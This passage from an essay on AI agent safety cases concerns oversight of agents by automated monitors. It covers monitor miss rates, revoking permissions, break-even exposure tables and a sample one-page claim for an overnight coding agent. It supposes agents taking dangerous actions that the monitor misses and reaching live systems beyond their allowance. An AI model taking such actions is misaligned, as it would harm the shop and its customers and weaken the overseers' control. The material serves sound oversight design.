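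Staging needs live evidence, someone with the authority to withdraw a permission, and another way to get the work done if that happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company did this with some of its own training. It paused higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks while it built a new monitor. It then resumed most of this training but kept some environments closed until someone could review them by hand.

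The usual failure is a permission that outlasts the reason for it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how Microsoft Copilot kept returning cached material from GitHub projects after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Keys and internal software from more than 20,000 projects remained retrievable. Approved work waiting in a queue can cause the same problem on a smaller scale, so Shajari's system rejects any order approved before the agent's limits changed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends continuous checks, automated revocation, and reserving standing permissions for low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse.

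Continuous checks take a lot of resources, however. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that safety cases that update themselves face an overload of operational data and lack the tools and standards to process it. A team may also look only at damage and ignore near misses. To prevent this, Bhatia and Neuman propose that every automatic undo should leave a permanent mark on the agent's reputation, even if the undo repaired all the damage.

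Most teams would do best to start with a fixed limit, because it is the easiest to check and still works if their guesses about human behavior are wrong. They could use thresholds to decide when to raise the limit and an expiry date to make sure someone reviews it. A forecast is useful for choosing a limit that the team will not hit in the first week, but it is a weak basis for the whole claim.

### Objections to counting

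Counting wider use against a better monitor does not forbid that use, which is often the reason for buying the monitor. Chad Kunsman, the cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he weighs the time he would save against how catastrophic a mistake could be. That comparison requires some estimate of harm. If tired staff used to process the overnight refunds and made $500 of mistakes a month, the shop can fairly subtract those too.

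The shop should not subtract its own savings from its customers' losses and treat the result as a measure of safety. IST criticizes Anthropic's mountaineering comparison for treating AI risk as trust negotiated between an expert and a client. A climber chooses the guide and the mountain, but the shop's customers probably don't know that it has an agent.

Displacement is a better objection, because people who leave bypass mode are safer. A safety case can count this gain by using the oversight each user had before the switch as the starting point. The table shows the break-even expansion for different users who switch to a monitor that misses 11 per cent.

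| Earlier check | Earlier miss rate | Break-even expansion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.1 |
| Approval like that of Anthropic's testers | 86% | 7.8 |
| A fairly attentive person | 40% | 3.6 |
| A very careful person | 5% | 0.45 |

Someone who switches from bypass mode to the monitor can expand her agent's exposure a great deal before losing the safety benefit, but only because her starting point was so dangerous. A very careful reviewer who hands over to the monitor is worse off immediately, and would have to cut her agent's exposure by more than half to return to her original level of risk. A company with both kinds of user should calculate the effect separately for each.

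A developer chooses the defaults, measures the miss rate and writes the advice, though it can object that it does not choose what its customers' agents do and often cannot see it. Anthropic, for example, analyzes agents that customers build on its public API one tool call at a time and cannot reconstruct how the calls fit together. A developer can still publish the miss rate for each kind of action, along with the test conditions, and the customer can supply the number of actions and their severity. A safety case should name the person responsible for multiplying these figures.

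Leaving everything to the customer could also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* finds that weak standards can do so when they apply only to the company adapting a model. European rules already put some of the burden on developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the EU code expects developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's lifecycle. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the underlying law also requires these developers to track and report serious incidents. These duties concern systemic risks, so the shop is still mostly responsible for protecting its own order database.

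A safety case that leaves out growth rests on a guess that exposure will stay the same, which the usage records make one of the less likely possibilities. Forecasts of use are guesses too, but the break-even figure doesn't require one. A shop that cannot say whether exposure will grow by 50 or 150 per cent can still see that the result would be 1.5 or 2.5 times current exposure, both below 2.6. If it thinks exposure could grow fourfold, its claim depends on which break-even figure is right, and it should set a limit.

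The last objection is that rivals will expand anyway, so a company that counts the risk will only fall behind. The behaviour of the losing players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives this some support. But competition does not always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how catastrophic risks might arise, points out that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. An online shop that loses its customers' orders is not obviously ahead of a slower competitor. If the shop still decides it has to expand to keep up, its safety case should include the expansion, because competitive pressure does not reduce the risk.

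### A model claim for an overnight coding agent

The shop could state its claim on one page. The figures here are invented, but the miss rate is close to the one in Anthropic's experiment.

> From 1 January to 31 March, the coding agent may work overnight on the test copy of the shop's systems. The shop claims that the agent's expected harm will be below $1,000 a month. The agent will take at most 6,000 actions a month, three times its office-hours work, and attempt at most 30 dangerous ones, including those the monitor blocks. Each dangerous action would cost about $200 to repair. In overnight trial runs, the monitor missed 33 of 300 different dangerous actions, including edits to project files. Its true miss rate is probably below 15 per cent, so the expected harm is at most 30 × 0.15 × $200 = $900 a month. If the monitor failed completely, the harm would be about $6,000 a month. The agent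 has no password for any live system and cannot delete the backups, and its settings prevent it from sending code outside the company. The shop will reassess this claim before the agent exceeds either limit or gains a new tool or password, and before anyone changes the agent's model or the monitor. The agent returns to office hours the same day if it reaches a live system, if the month's damage passes $1,000, or if nobody has reviewed a random sample of its actions that week. The head of engineering is responsible for this claim, and permission for overnight work ends on 31 March unless she renews it with new test results.
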